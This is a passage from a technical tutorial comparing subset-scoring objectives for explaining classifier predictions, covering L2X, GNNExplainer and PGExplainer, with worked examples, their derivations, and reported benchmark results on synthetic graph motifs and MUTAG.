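Let $q$ be the prediction from a subset, whether it is a masked prediction, a surrogate model's output or the subset conditional. The entropy score, the L2X score from Theorem 1 and the one-class score all have the form

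$$-\sum_y w(y)\log q(y),$$

and they differ only in the weights $w$. In the entropy score, the weights are $q$ itself. In the L2X score they are the full prediction $p(y|x)$, and in the one-class score the chosen class has weight 1 and every other class has weight 0.

Suppose a three-class network predicts (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) from the full input, and class 1 is the chosen class. Of three equal-sized subsets of the input, A gives (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), B gives (0.85, 0.05, 0.10) and C gives (0.58, 0.32, 0.10). Scores are in nats, and lower is better.

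| Score | Weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the subset's prediction | $q$ | **0.394** | 0.518 | 0.911 |
| Cross-entropy with the full prediction | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 2.129 | 1.226 | **0.899** |
| Cross-entropy with class 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2.996 | **0.163** | 0.545 |

The entropy score selects subset A, which makes the network confident in class 2. The one-class score selects B, and the full-prediction score selects C, the only subset that roughly preserves the output.

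A perfect subset, one that reproduces (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) exactly, would have an entropy of 0.898. It would score worse than both A and B on the entropy score, which penalises a subset for reproducing the uncertainty in the network's original prediction. On the full-prediction score, 0.898 is the lowest value any subset can reach, and C is only 0.001 above it. On the one-class score, the perfect subset gets $-\log 0.6 = 0.511$, which is much worse than B.

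B is useful if a user wants to know what in the input supports class 1, because it contains the strongest evidence for that class. But it is misleading if the user wants to know why the network gave these probabilities, because the network assigned class 2 half the probability of class 1 and B makes class 2 look negligible.

The choice of target matters just as much. Suppose class 2 is the true class, and someone asks how the network could have predicted it. The one-class scores for class 2 are 0.105 for A, 2.996 for B and 1.139 for C. A is the best subset here, though it was the worst for explaining class 1.

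If the prediction on the full input is close to certain, the L2X and one-class scores have similar weights and usually rank subsets the same way. The difference between the scores therefore matters most for inputs where the prediction is uncertain.

### How the scores average to one entropy

Papers justify all three scores by the same argument from mutual information. The argument is right in the sense that, for a fixed subset $S$, all three scores average to $H(Y|X_S)$ when the subset conditional is used as the prediction and the class is drawn from the full prediction.

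For a single input $x$, averaging the one-class score $-\log p(y|x_S)$ over classes $y$ drawn from the full prediction gives the L2X score. Averaging the L2X score over all inputs that share the values $x_S$ gives the entropy score, and averaging that over $x_S$ gives $H(Y|X_S)$. These last two steps are the same ones that reconciled Theorem 1 with the four-line derivation.

Suppose exactly two film reviews contain the word "superb", and they are equally likely. The network gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 for one review and 0.6 for the other. The subset conditional for "superb" is then 0.75 for positive and 0.25 for negative.

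| Score | Review at 0.9 | Review at 0.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the subset conditional | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.562 |
| Cross-entropy with the full prediction | 0.398 | 0.727 | 0.562 |
| One-class score, class drawn from the full prediction | 0.288 or 1.386 | 0.288 or 1.386 | 0.562 |
| One-class score, always the top class | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0.288 |

In the third row, the score is 0.288 when the draw is "positive" and 1.386 when it is "negative". "Positive" comes up three quarters of the time, so the average is $0.75\cdot 0.288+0.25\cdot 1.386=0.562$.

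The last row is what the deprecated PyTorch Geometric wrapper does, and it breaks the link between the one-class score and the other two. "Positive" is the top class for both reviews, so "negative" never enters the average, even though its mean probability is a quarter. As a result, the top-class score can rise when the conditional entropy falls. Suppose the second review also contains the word "boring" and the first doesn't. Adding this word's presence or absence to the subset distinguishes the two reviews, so the conditional entropy falls from 0.562 to 0.499. But the top-class score rises from 0.288 to 0.308, because $-\log 0.9$ and $-\log 0.6$ average to more than $-\log 0.75$ (again by Jensen's inequality). A search that minimises the top-class score would therefore leave out the informative word.

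If the user cares about the label and not the probabilities, it is consistent to define $Y$ as the top class itself. The full prediction then puts probability 1 on a single class, which makes the L2X score and the one-class score identical. The subset conditional also changes: it becomes the share of matching inputs for which each class comes out on top. Both reviews with "superb" come out positive, so this share is 1 for "positive", which means "superb" alone determines the label and "boring" adds no information. A method that puts the network's softmax probabilities into the one-class score uses one definition of $Y$ for the target and another for the prediction, and the averages above don't apply to it.

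The step from the L2X score to the entropy fails for a different reason. It averages over every input that shares the values $x_S$, but the selector can choose different subsets for different inputs. Suppose a selector shows "superb" for the review at 0.9 and some other word for the review at 0.6. The average L2X score for "superb" then covers only the first review and is 0.398, while the entropy of the subset conditional is still 0.562. The L2X score still equals the one-class score with drawn classes, since that equality holds for each input separately.

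GNNExplainer with its cross-entropy objective departs from the identity in three ways. It searches for a new subgraph for each graph, fixes the class, and uses the model's prediction on the masked graph instead of the class distribution conditional on the subset, which the identity requires.

Covert and colleagues group existing methods partly by which of these averages each method takes. A method can score the loss on one label, average that loss over the possible labels for one input, or average it over the whole dataset. L2X scores the loss against the network's full output. None of the six kinds of score they find among their 26 methods is the entropy of the subset's own prediction.

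### The one-class score as pointwise mutual information

The one-class score does have an information-theoretic meaning of its own. Rearranging the definition of pointwise mutual information gives

$$\log p(c|x_S)=\mathrm{pmi}(x_S,c)+\log p(c).$$

For a fixed class $c$, the term $\log p(c)$ is the same for every subset, so the subset with the lowest one-class score has the highest pointwise mutual information with $c$. Covert and colleagues state this result for methods that score the loss on the correct label. They assume that the network is optimal because their label comes from the data. If the class comes from the network's own output, the result requires only that the prediction from the subset equal the subset conditional.

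Suppose class 1 in the three-class example has a frequency of 0.4 in the data, and the predictions from A, B and C are the class probabilities conditional on those subsets. The complete input then has $\log(0.6/0.4)=0.405$ nats of pointwise information about class 1. Subset A has −2.079 nats, C has 0.372, and B has 0.754, almost twice as much as the complete input.

This can't happen with mutual information, where the complete input is always at least as informative as any part. The difference comes from the hidden features. The pointwise information in the complete input splits into two parts:

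$$\mathrm{pmi}(x,c)=\mathrm{pmi}(x_S,c)+\log\frac{p(c|x)}{p(c|x_S)}.$$

For B the last term is $\log(0.6/0.85)=-0.348$. The features outside B are evidence against class 1, and hiding them improves the score. In the review "The plot drags, but the acting is superb", hiding "drags" can improve the one-class score for "positive", even though "drags" is part of why the network wasn't more confident.

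Fong and Vedaldi's photograph of a truck shows the same effect in a real network. Blurring the back bumper raised the probability of "truck", which lowers the one-class score from 0.333 to 0.163 nats. (These are masked predictions, so some of the rise may be a reaction to the blur and not to the loss of the bumper.)

The overshoot is at most $-\log p(c|x)$, since no probability can exceed 1. This limit is 0.511 nats for the prediction of 0.6 and 0.020 nats for a prediction of 0.98.

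A one-class score is easier to interpret when compared with the score of the complete input, here $-\log 0.6=0.511$, and the score of a prediction based only on the class frequencies, here $-\log 0.4=0.916$. B scores 0.163, below both, so it overstates the network's confidence. C scores 0.545, between the two and close to the complete input. A scores 2.996, above both, so it is evidence against the class it is supposed to explain. The search always returns a subset, but with a tight size limit even the best one may score above 0.916, and the objective has no term that detects this.

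The class frequencies also matter when comparing explanations of different classes. In the spam example, spam is rare, so the word "prize" has 1.386 nats of pointwise information about spam (the 2 bits computed earlier), while the absence of the word has only 0.134 nats about "not spam". The one-class score, where lower is better, ranks them the other way, with 0.693 nats for spam when the word is present and 0 for "not spam" when it is absent.

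The one-class score also depends only on the probability of the explained class, so it doesn't reflect changes among the other classes. For example, a subset D that gives (0.58, 0.02, 0.40) has the same one-class score as C, 0.545. Under D, though, class 2 has almost no probability, and the main competitor of class 1 is class 3, which had little probability in the full prediction. The cross-entropy with the full prediction distinguishes the two subsets, at 0.899 for C and 1.592 for D.

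### Earlier scores for a single class

Methods that score one class are older than GNNExplainer. Fong and Vedaldi's preservation game minimises the size of the mask minus the network's score for the target class. If that score is a softmax probability and the mask's size is fixed, the same mask is best for this game and for one-class cross-entropy, because the logarithm preserves order. If size is penalised instead of fixed, the best masks can differ. Raising the probability from 0.05 to 0.10 gains 0.05 in the preservation game, and raising it from 0.45 to 0.90 gains 0.45. Both changes lower the cross-entropy by 0.693 nats, so under that objective they would justify the same number of extra pixels.

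Fong and Vedaldi describe the aim of the game as keeping the target's score at least as high as it was for the original image. Their formula has no such threshold, so it still rewards increases beyond the original score. Adding the threshold would remove that reward, but B would still pass (0.85 is more than 0.6) and C would narrowly fail.

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko had already proposed scores for one class in 2008, for classifiers in general. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017), which applies their method to deep networks, describes a feature $x_i$ as relevant to class $c$ if the prediction changes when the feature is unknown. The method therefore compares $p(c|x)$ with $p(c|x_{\setminus i})$, where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without feature $i$. To obtain the second probability, one can mark the feature as unknown, but few classifiers allow this. One can also retrain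 the classifier without the feature, but this is infeasible for deep networks on images. The remaining option is to average the prediction over the feature's possible values. If each value is weighted by its probability given the rest of the input, this average equals the subset conditional for all features but one. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko approximate it by assuming that the feature is independent of the others.

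They compare the two probabilities in three ways. The plain difference is $p(c|x)-p(c|x_{\setminus i})$. The information difference is the difference of the logarithms,

$$\log p(c|x)-\log p(c|x_{\setminus i}),$$

which is how much the one-class score worsens when the feature goes missing. The weight of evidence uses the odds, $p/(1-p)$, instead of the probability:

$$\log\frac{p(c|x)}{1-p(c|x)}-\log\frac{p(c|x_{\setminus i})}{1-p(c|x_{\setminus i})}.$$

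In all three, a negative value means that the feature was evidence against the class, as *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) points out: without it, the classifier would be more certain of the class. Three features that each lower the probability by 0.08 when they go missing show how much the choice matters (values in nats, although Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko use base-2 logarithms):

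| Probability with the feature | Without it | Difference | Information difference | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.085 | 1.695 |
| 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.157 | 0.321 |
| 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 2.197 | 2.281 |

The information difference for the first feature is small because the class probabilities, 0.98 and 0.90, are similar. The weight of evidence is large because the probability of the other classes combined rises fivefold, from 0.02 to 0.10. Neither measure is wrong, but they can produce quite different heatmaps.

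These scores come from deleting one feature at a time, so they can misassign credit when features overlap or interact. According to *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks*, one unknown pixel should rarely change a network's prediction, which leaves almost every pixel with a score near 0. If either of two words of praise in a review is enough to keep the verdict, neither word gets any credit. For the exclusive-or of two bits, each bit has an information difference of 0.693 nats, so their sum is twice the information the pair provides.

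Using odds instead of probabilities does not make the choice of subset sensitive to rival classes. The odds of class 1 against everything else rise whenever its probability rises, so B still has the highest odds, and C and D are still tied. Naming a specific rival does help. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) defines the weight of evidence for a hypothesis $h$ from evidence $e$ as $\log\frac{P(e|h)}{P(e|\bar h)}$, where $\bar h$ means "not $h$", and allows any alternative hypothesis in place of $\bar h$. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds after seeing the evidence equal the log-odds before it plus this weight.

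If classes 1 and 2 are equally common, the weight of evidence for class 1 against class 2 is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. It is 0.693 for the complete input, 0.595 for C, 2.833 for B and 3.367 for D. This quantity clearly separates C and D, which the one-class score could not do. But maximising it would make the overshoot worse, since D has the highest value. A search for a faithful subset would have to match the value for the complete input.

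*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) avoids the problem by not searching for a subset. Its algorithm explains a prediction in steps, each of which divides the remaining classes into a group to keep and a group to rule out. In a medical example, the first step explains why the model favours viral diseases over bacterial ones. The user sees the log-odds of the two groups before any evidence, and the weight of evidence from each feature or group of features. These weights add up to the total for the complete input, so the chart shows evidence against the favoured diseases as a negative bar. A one-class search would have hidden that evidence.

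## How are good subsets found when there are too many to try?

Whichever of these scores a method uses, it has to find the subset with the lowest one. The direct way is to score every subset of the permitted size. Choosing two of ten features gives 45 subsets. Choosing four of the 49 patches in an image of a handwritten digit gives $\binom{49}{4}=211{,}876$, and a computer can still try them all. But choosing ten words from a 400-word film review gives $\binom{400}{10}\approx 2.6\times10^{19}$ subsets, which would take about 800,000 years to score at a million per second. Graphs have the same problem, because a graph with $M$ edges has $2^M$ sets of edges, which is more than a billion for a molecule with 30 bonds.

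Adding one feature at a time requires far fewer scores than trying every subset. Choosing ten words out of 400 takes $400+399+\dots+391=3{,}955$ scores. But this method can fail on the exclusive-or of two bits. Each bit alone is as uninformative as an irrelevant feature, so the first pick is a guess. If the limit is two features and the first pick is wrong, there is no room for both bits.

L2X and GNNExplainer instead replace the yes-or-no choice for each feature with a number that can vary continuously, then adjust all the numbers at once by gradient descent.

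### L2X: a trained predictor in place of the subset conditional

L2X first needs a cheap stand-in for the subset conditional, which is too expensive to compute. Take a fixed subset $S$ and any predictor $q(y|x_S)$ that guesses the class from the visible features. Its average cross-entropy with the full prediction is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y p(y|x)\log\frac{1}{q(y|x_S)}\Big]=H(Y|X_S)+\mathbb{E}_{x_S}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x_S)\,\|\,q(y|x_S)\big)\big]\ \ge\ H(Y|X_S).$$

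The predictor $q$ gives the same answer for all inputs that share the visible values, and the full predictions for those inputs average to the subset conditional, so the average loss reduces to the cross-entropy between the subset conditional and $q$. This loss is never below the conditional entropy, and only the subset conditional reaches that minimum.

For the word "superb", the subset conditional is 0.75/0.25, which has an entropy of 0.562 nats. A predictor that outputs 0.9 and 0.1 has a cross-entropy of 0.655, a gap of 0.092, and one that always outputs 0.5 and 0.5 has a cross-entropy of 0.693. Training with the usual classification loss closes this gap. Subtracting the cross-entropy from $H(Y)$ gives the lower bound on mutual information that justifies the surrogate model. The bound is called variational because one varies the predictor $q$ to tighten it.

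The bound protects against overrating a fixed subset, but it can still rank subsets wrongly. If one subset has a conditional entropy of 0.50 and a gap of 0.10, and another has 0.55 and 0.02, the search selects the second, less informative subset because the predictor's smaller gap gives it the lower total (0.57 versus 0.60).

Each subset needs its own distribution $q$, and there are $2.6\times10^{19}$ ways to choose ten words out of 400, so Chen and colleagues train a single network for all subsets. This network, L2X's surrogate model, takes the original input with the hidden features set to zero. For text, they replace each hidden word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the word) with a zero vector. The network receives no list of which features are hidden, so it can't tell a hidden feature from one whose value is really zero. Chen and colleagues assume continuous features,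 which are practically never exactly zero, but this assumption is doubtful for their digit images, where most of the background is black.

### How L2X samples ten words and keeps a gradient

The selector is another network that takes the input and gives every feature an importance score. Training it requires the gradient, which is how the loss responds to small changes in the scores. Picking ten words outright gives no useful gradient, because a small change in a score usually leaves the selection the same and occasionally swaps one word for another. The REINFORCE family of techniques can still estimate a gradient from many random picks, but Chen and colleagues chose the Gumbel-softmax relaxation because earlier work had found that its estimates vary less.

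For a single pick, the selector's scores define a probability $p_i$ for each feature. The algorithm draws a number $u_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1 for each feature, turns it into noise, and computes a share:

$$G_i=-\log(-\log u_i),\qquad C_i=\frac{\exp\{(\log p_i+G_i)/\tau\}}{\sum_j\exp\{(\log p_j+G_j)/\tau\}}.$$

This particular noise has a convenient property: feature $i$ has the largest $\log p_i+G_i$ with probability exactly $p_i$. So taking the largest is the same as drawing a feature at random from the selector's distribution. The shares $C_i$ are a soft version of "take the largest", and they change smoothly with the scores. The temperature $\tau$ sets how soft they are. Here is one draw with three features:

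| Feature | $p_i$ | $u_i$ | $\log p_i+G_i$ | Share at $\tau=1$ | Share at $\tau=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.144 | 0.377 | 0.012 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.296 | 0.586 | 0.988 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −2.488 | 0.036 | 0.000 |

This draw selects feature 2, although over many draws feature 1 would be selected 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues use $\tau=0.1$ in all their experiments, which makes the shares nearly 0 or 1.

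To keep $k$ features, the algorithm repeats the draw $k$ times and builds a soft mask from the largest share each feature received across the draws. The draws are independent, so they can land on the same feature, which happens 46% of the time with two draws from the distribution above. The surrogate therefore often trains on fewer than $k$ features, though the final explanation always has $k$.

One training step goes like this:

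1. Take a batch of inputs and the network's full predictions for them. This needs no human labels.
2. Run the selector on each input, draw the noise and compute the soft mask.
3. Multiply each input by its mask and run the surrogate on the product.
4. Compute the cross-entropy between the full prediction and the surrogate's prediction.
5. Adjust the weights of the selector and the surrogate together to lower it.

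Training the selector and surrogate together means the surrogate only has to be accurate on subsets the selector tends to pick. That is far easier than being accurate on all subsets, but the selector can then learn to encode the class in its choice of subset, and the surrogate can learn to decode it. In the extreme case, the surrogate can predict the class from which single pixel the selector picks.

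After training, explaining an input takes one pass through the selector, and the $k$ highest-scoring features are the explanation. LIME and Kernel SHAP instead need thousands of runs of the original network per input. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs around the input, and Kernel SHAP estimates how to divide credit among features by a rule from game theory.

### What L2X achieved in 2018

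Chen and colleagues first tested L2X on four synthetic tasks with ten features each, where they knew which features mattered. In three of the tasks the features are independent draws from a bell curve. The probability of class 1 is proportional to one of these expressions:

- Exclusive-or: $\exp(X_1X_2)$.
- Orange skin: $\exp(X_1^2+X_2^2+X_3^2+X_4^2-4)$, which puts one class in a shell around the other.
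- Nonlinear additive: $\exp(-100\sin(2X_1)+2|X_2|+X_3+\exp(-X_4))$.

In the switching task, the first feature comes from one of two well-separated bell curves. If it comes from one curve, features 2 to 5 determine the class by the orange-skin rule, and if it comes from the other, features 6 to 9 determine it by the additive rule. A method that ranks features once for the whole dataset can't solve this task.

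They trained a network with three hidden layers on each task and compared L2X with LIME, Kernel SHAP and three gradient-based methods: saliency, gradient times input, and DeepLIFT. For each of 10,000 validation inputs, they recorded the median rank each method gave the true features. L2X was best on the additive and switching tasks, and tied with DeepLIFT and Kernel SHAP on the exclusive-or task. On the orange skin task, every method came close to the optimum, and L2X and LIME were the most stable across inputs.

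The median rank is a lenient measure. With four true features, the ideal ranks 1, 2, 3 and 4 have a median of 2.5, but so do the ranks 1, 2, 3 and 10, where the method puts a true feature last. These tasks also have only ten features, so there are at most 252 subsets of the right size, and trying them all would have been easy. The results show that the relaxation finds good subsets, but they don't test it when there are too many subsets to try.

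Chen and colleagues used 50,000 labelled film reviews from IMDB, half of them for training, and explained a convolutional network with 90% test accuracy by keeping ten words per review. When they ran the network on those ten words, with zeros in place of the rest, its prediction matched the one it made from the full text for over 90% of the reviews. They also asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge the sentiment of 500 reviews from the ten words. The workers agreed with the network 84.4% of the time, compared with 83.3% reported in an earlier paper for people who read the complete reviews. The workers found some sets of ten words neutral, and Chen and colleagues put those reviews in neither class, so the 84.4% depends on whether they also counted them as errors.

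For a second network, which reads reviews sentence by sentence, L2X selected one sentence per review. The network's prediction from that sentence alone matched its original prediction for 84.4% or 84.9% of reviews (the paper gives both figures), and human judgements matched the original prediction for 77.4%.

A small network trained to tell the digits 3 and 8 apart reached 99.7% accuracy on 1,984 test images. Four patches of 4 × 4 pixels, about 8% of the image, were enough to keep the network's prediction for 95.8% of the images.

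These accuracies are high for such small subsets. But for text and digits the paper reports accuracies only for L2X, so we can't tell how ten random words or ten words chosen by another method would have done. The matches come from the original network's predictions on masked inputs, not from the surrogate that L2X trains, so they are a fairly independent check on the selector.

### GNNExplainer: a soft mask on every edge

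GNNExplainer (Ying and colleagues, 2019) starts from the computation graph of the node to be explained, which usually has fewer than 100 nodes, and gives every edge a weight between 0 and 1. The graph network multiplies each message by the weight of the edge it travels along, so an edge with weight 0.3 passes on 30% of its message. The method trains no second network and uses no inputs besides the one being explained.

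They interpret these weights as probabilities. An edge with weight 0.3 is present in 30% of random subgraphs, independently of the other edges. Physicists call this independence assumption a mean-field approximation. It prevents the search from representing dependence between edges. If two bonds matter only together, the natural distribution includes both half the time and neither the other half. With independent edges at 0.5, half of the random subgraphs contain exactly one of the two bonds, which is useless on its own.

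The objective is then the average conditional entropy over random subgraphs. Estimating it would take many runs of the network per step, so Ying and colleagues average the subgraphs first and run the network once on the result:

$$\mathbb{E}_{G_S}\big[H(Y|G=G_S)\big]\quad\longrightarrow\quad H\big(Y|G=\mathbb{E}[G_S]\big).$$

The averaged subgraph is the soft-masked graph. Ying and colleagues justify the step with Jensen's inequality, writing that if the objective is convex, its value at the averaged subgraph is an upper bound on its average over subgraphs. Minimising an upper bound would also limit the quantity below it. But for a convex function, Jensen's inequality makes the value at the average a lower bound, and an upper bound would need a concave function. They also acknowledge that the convexity assumption does not hold for neural networks, so the inequality guarantees neither bound.

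The two sides can be far apart. In a graph where a single edge decides the class, the network might give "toxic" a probability of 0.99 with the edge, 0.01 without it, and 0.5 at half strength. If the edge has a probability of one half, the average entropy over the two real subgraphs is 0.08 bits, whereas the entropy on the soft graph is 1 bit. The opposite can also happen, because training a graph network on whole edges doesn't ensure sensible outputs on half an edge. The network might give "toxic" a probability of 0.5 both with and without the edge but 0.99 at half strength. The soft graph then has an entropy of 0.08 bits and looks like an excellent explanation, although the network gives both classes equal probability on each real subgraph.

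Ying and colleagues defend the step empirically. They found that minimising this objective, with penalties added, often leads to a local minimum that gives a good explanation. This is a fair claim about the networks they tried, but the mathematics doesn't support the link from the average entropy to the quantity the algorithm minimises.

Gradient descent adjusts the edge weights for 100 to 300 steps, usually to minimise the cross-entropy for one class instead of the entropy. The method can also learn a mask over node features. It fills hidden features with values drawn at random from the nodes in the subgraph rather than with zeros, because zero may be a meaningful value.

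Finally, thresholding turns the soft mask into a subgraph. The code looks for the highest threshold that leaves an explanation of at least the desired size, then keeps the connected piece that contains the node. Ying and colleagues set the desired size to that of the true explanation on synthetic data and to 10 on real data. The network never runs on the resulting subgraph during the search, so its prediction on the subgraph can differ from its prediction on the soft mask. Checking this takes one extra run.

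### Two quantities called entropy

Nothing so far stops the search from leaving every edge at weight 0.5, or from keeping all of them. Ying and colleagues therefore add penalties to the objective. The Deep Graph Library's version of the method by Ying and colleagues writes the objective for the edges as

$$\ell(y,\hat y)+\alpha_1\|M\|_1+\alpha_2 H(M),$$

with matching terms for node features. Here $\ell$ is the prediction loss, $\|M\|_1$ is the sum of the edge weights, and $H(M)$ is the mask entropy. The defaults are $\alpha_1=0.005$ and $\alpha_2=1$.

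The mask entropy is easy to mistake for the conditional entropy of the output, since papers use the letter $H$ for both and minimise both. To compute the mask entropy, one treats each weight $m_e$ as the probability of a coin and adds up the coins' entropies:

$$H(M)=-\sum_e\big[m_e\log m_e+(1-m_e)\log(1-m_e)\big].$$

It measures how undecided the mask is about which edges to keep, whereas the conditional entropy measures how undecided the network is about the class. The two can differ completely, as in these cases with ten edges:

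| Edge weights | Masked prediction | Mask entropy | Entropy of the masked prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| three at 1, seven at 0 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| all ten at 0.5 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 10 bits | 0.08 bits |

Lowering the mask's entropy pushes its weights toward 0 or 1 so that thresholding them barely changes the mask. Low entropy therefore does not indicate how informative the subgraph is.

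The entropy penalty doesn't make explanations small either, although the library's documentation describes it as making the mask sparser. Entropy falls as an edge's weight moves away from 0.5 in either direction, so the penalty pushes an edge at 0.4 towards 0 but an edge at 0.6 towards 1. A mask that keeps all the edges has a mask entropy of 0. Only the size penalty favours removing edges. The outcome also depends on the starting weights, because the entropy penalty pushes each edge further from 0.5 on whichever side it is early in the search.

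### One search per input or one trained selector

GNNExplainer starts from scratch for every prediction. PGExplainer, the method from *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, keeps the independent edges but trains a small network to produce their probabilities, much as L2X trains its selector. For each edge, the small network takes the graph network's internal representations of the two nodes that the edge connects (and of the node to be explained, if there is one) and returns a number $\omega$. A random draw $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1 turns $\omega$ into an edge weight:

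$$\hat e=\sigma\Big(\frac{\log\epsilon-\log(1-\epsilon)+\omega}{\tau}\Big).$$

This is the two-option case of the Gumbel-softmax relaxation. As $\tau$ approaches 0, the weight becomes 1 with probability $\sigma(\omega)$ and 0 otherwise. The loss is the cross-entropy between the model's predictions on the full graph and on the sampled graph, averaged over many draws and many training graphs. PGExplainer doesn't need the Jensen step because it averages the losses of sampled graphs rather than the graphs themselves.

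In practice, the samples are still far from real subgraphs. PGExplainer lowers the temperature from 5 to 2 during training and reports that these relatively high values work well. For an edge with a probability of one half and a draw of $\epsilon=0.8$, the weight is 0.57 at $\tau=5$ and 0.67 at $\tau=2$. At L2X's temperature of 0.1, it would be practically 1. So the graph network still runs on partial edges, with the same uncertainty about how it responds to them.

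A trained selector is faster overall when there are many predictions to explain. For a graph with $|E|$ edges, PGExplainer takes time proportional to $|E|$, and GNNExplainer takes time proportional to $T|E|$, where $T$ is the number of optimisation steps. In *Towards Inductive and Efficient Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, the journal version of the PGExplainer paper, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024) measured 410 to 935 milliseconds per explanation for GNNExplainer and 6 to 80 for PGExplainer, a speed-up of up to 108 times. That figure excludes training, which they list at 4.6 to 43 seconds depending on the dataset. If these are total training times, PGExplainer becomes faster overall after about 8 explanations on the dataset with the shortest training time and about 107 on the one with the longest.

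The two approaches also fail in different ways. A search on one graph fits one free parameter per edge to a single prediction. With no other graphs to constrain it, it can settle on a pattern of partial weights that happens to make the network confident. A trained selector shares its parameters across many graphs, so such accidents tend to cancel out. However, it may learn what usually matters for a class and highlight that on a graph where the network relied on something else. It may also do badly on graphs unlike those it trained on.

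The evidence on training size is consistent with this. As the number of training instances for PGExplainer increased from 1 to 30, its accuracy on unseen instances rose and varied less between runs. With one instance, the method is in effect a search on a single graph.

### Planted motifs

To test whether an explanation is correct, Ying and colleagues built graphs in which they knew the answer. Each of four datasets starts from a base graph, either a random one or a binary tree, to which they attach 80 copies of a small motif:

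- BA-Shapes: five-node "houses" on a random graph of 300 nodes, plus some random extra edges.
- BA-Community: two such graphs joined together, with node features.
- Tree-Cycles: six-node rings on a tree.
- Tree-Grid: 3 × 3 grids on a tree.

A graph network learns to predict each node's role, such as the top of a house-shaped motif. The explanation should consist of the motif's edges. Its score is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random motif edge has a higher weight than a random edge outside the motif. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

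Ying and colleagues report that GNNExplainer beat two alternatives by 17.1% on average, with the largest gain, 43.0%, on Tree-Grid. One alternative uses gradients, and the other uses the attention weights of a different kind of graph network. Both figures match the AUCs that Luo and colleagues list for the same datasets if they are relative gains and the average is taken over both alternatives. The 43.0% compares GNNExplainer's AUC of 0.875 on Tree-Grid with the weaker alternative's 0.612. The gain over the stronger alternative, which scored 0.667, is 31% on Tree-Grid and averages 13% over the four datasets.

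Luo and colleagues also list two datasets where the network classifies whole graphs. BA-2motifs contains random graphs, each with either a house-shaped pattern or a five-node ring. MUTAG contains 4,337 molecules, labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium.

| Dataset | Best gradient or attention method | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.882 | 0.925 | 0.963 |
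| BA-Community | 0.750 | 0.836 | 0.945 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.905 | 0.948 | 0.987 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.667 | 0.875 | 0.907 |
| BA-2motifs | 0.773 | 0.742 | 0.926 |
| MUTAG | 0.783 | 0.727 | 0.873 |

GNNExplainer is less accurate than a gradient method on both of the added datasets. Its original experiments could not have revealed this because they measured accuracy only for node classification. PGExplainer is the most accurate on every dataset, but the 24.7% lead that the paper reports on BA-2motifs is over GNNExplainer, and its lead over the best gradient method is about 20%. The added datasets also suit a trained selector especially well, since the same motif explains every graph of a class.

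The result on MUTAG depends on which parts of a molecule count as the correct explanation. In 2019, Ying and colleagues considered GNNExplainer successful when it highlighted carbon rings together with the chemical groups NH₂ and NO₂. The 2020 PGExplainer paper notes that carbon rings occur in harmless molecules too, so it accepts only the two groups as correct and counts a highlighted ring as a mistake.

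### What later comparisons found

Even a planted motif may be the wrong reference answer. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) ran a trained network on the house motif and on smaller pieces of it. The house led to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, but so did a square or a triangle, with similarly low entropy. A method that minimises entropy under a size limit should then return the triangle, and it would get a lower AUC for leaving out the rest of the house. The paper proposes using the smallest motif that is enough for the particular network as the reference instead.

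*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) compared eight explanation methods and found that they fail when the true explanation is a large subgraph. It also criticised some existing benchmarks because trivial methods, such as picking a random node or edge, can recover the true explanations.

Other comparisons train a new network on the explanations instead of checking them against a reference answer. *Robust Ante-hoc Graph Explainer using Bilevel Optimization* (2023) trained a graph network to classify molecules by mutagenicity from the selected edges alone. The network did poorly with the edges from GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, and better with those from two methods that learn the explanation while training the classifier, one of them the paper's own. *GNNX-BENCH* (2023) ran the reverse test for seven explanation methods on six datasets. It removed the edges that each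 method ranked as most important and retrained the network on the rest, and the accuracy stayed high. Either the methods had missed important edges, or the graphs contain the same evidence in more than one place. In the second case, the explanation may well be one of several sufficient ones.

The search may also return different subsets on different runs. In the PGExplainer paper, ten runs per dataset gave AUCs with standard deviations between 0.007 and 0.021, which suggests a stable method. But *LogicXGNN* (2025), which reproduced a baseline method called GLGExplainer that takes PGExplainer's explanations as input, found that the explanation quality of both methods depends strongly on the settings and the random seed, and that explanations can differ substantially from run to run. The two findings are compatible if the original experiments used settings that suit their datasets. A user with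 a new dataset doesn't have such settings and, without a planted motif, can't compute an AUC to tune them. Comparing the subsets found with several seeds at least shows whether the explanation depends on the seed.

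## What decides how large the explanation should be?

No part of the input is more informative than the whole under the subset conditional, so every search so far needed a size limit, such as ten words per review, four patches per digit or a penalty on each edge.

A method can fix the number of features, charge a price for the information that the subset carries about the input, or tolerate a certain loss of accuracy and look for the smallest subset within it. Suppose a classifier has five input features, each an independent fair bit, and the best subset of each size has this much mutual information with the prediction:

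| Features kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (bits) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

A limit of two features gives a subset with 0.80 bits. Since $k$ of these features carry $k$ bits about the input, a penalty of 0.07 per bit gives three features, because the third adds 0.10 bits and the fourth only 0.04. A tolerated loss of 0.02 bits gives four features. The numbers in the table are calculated using information theory, but the user chooses the limit, the penalty and the tolerance.

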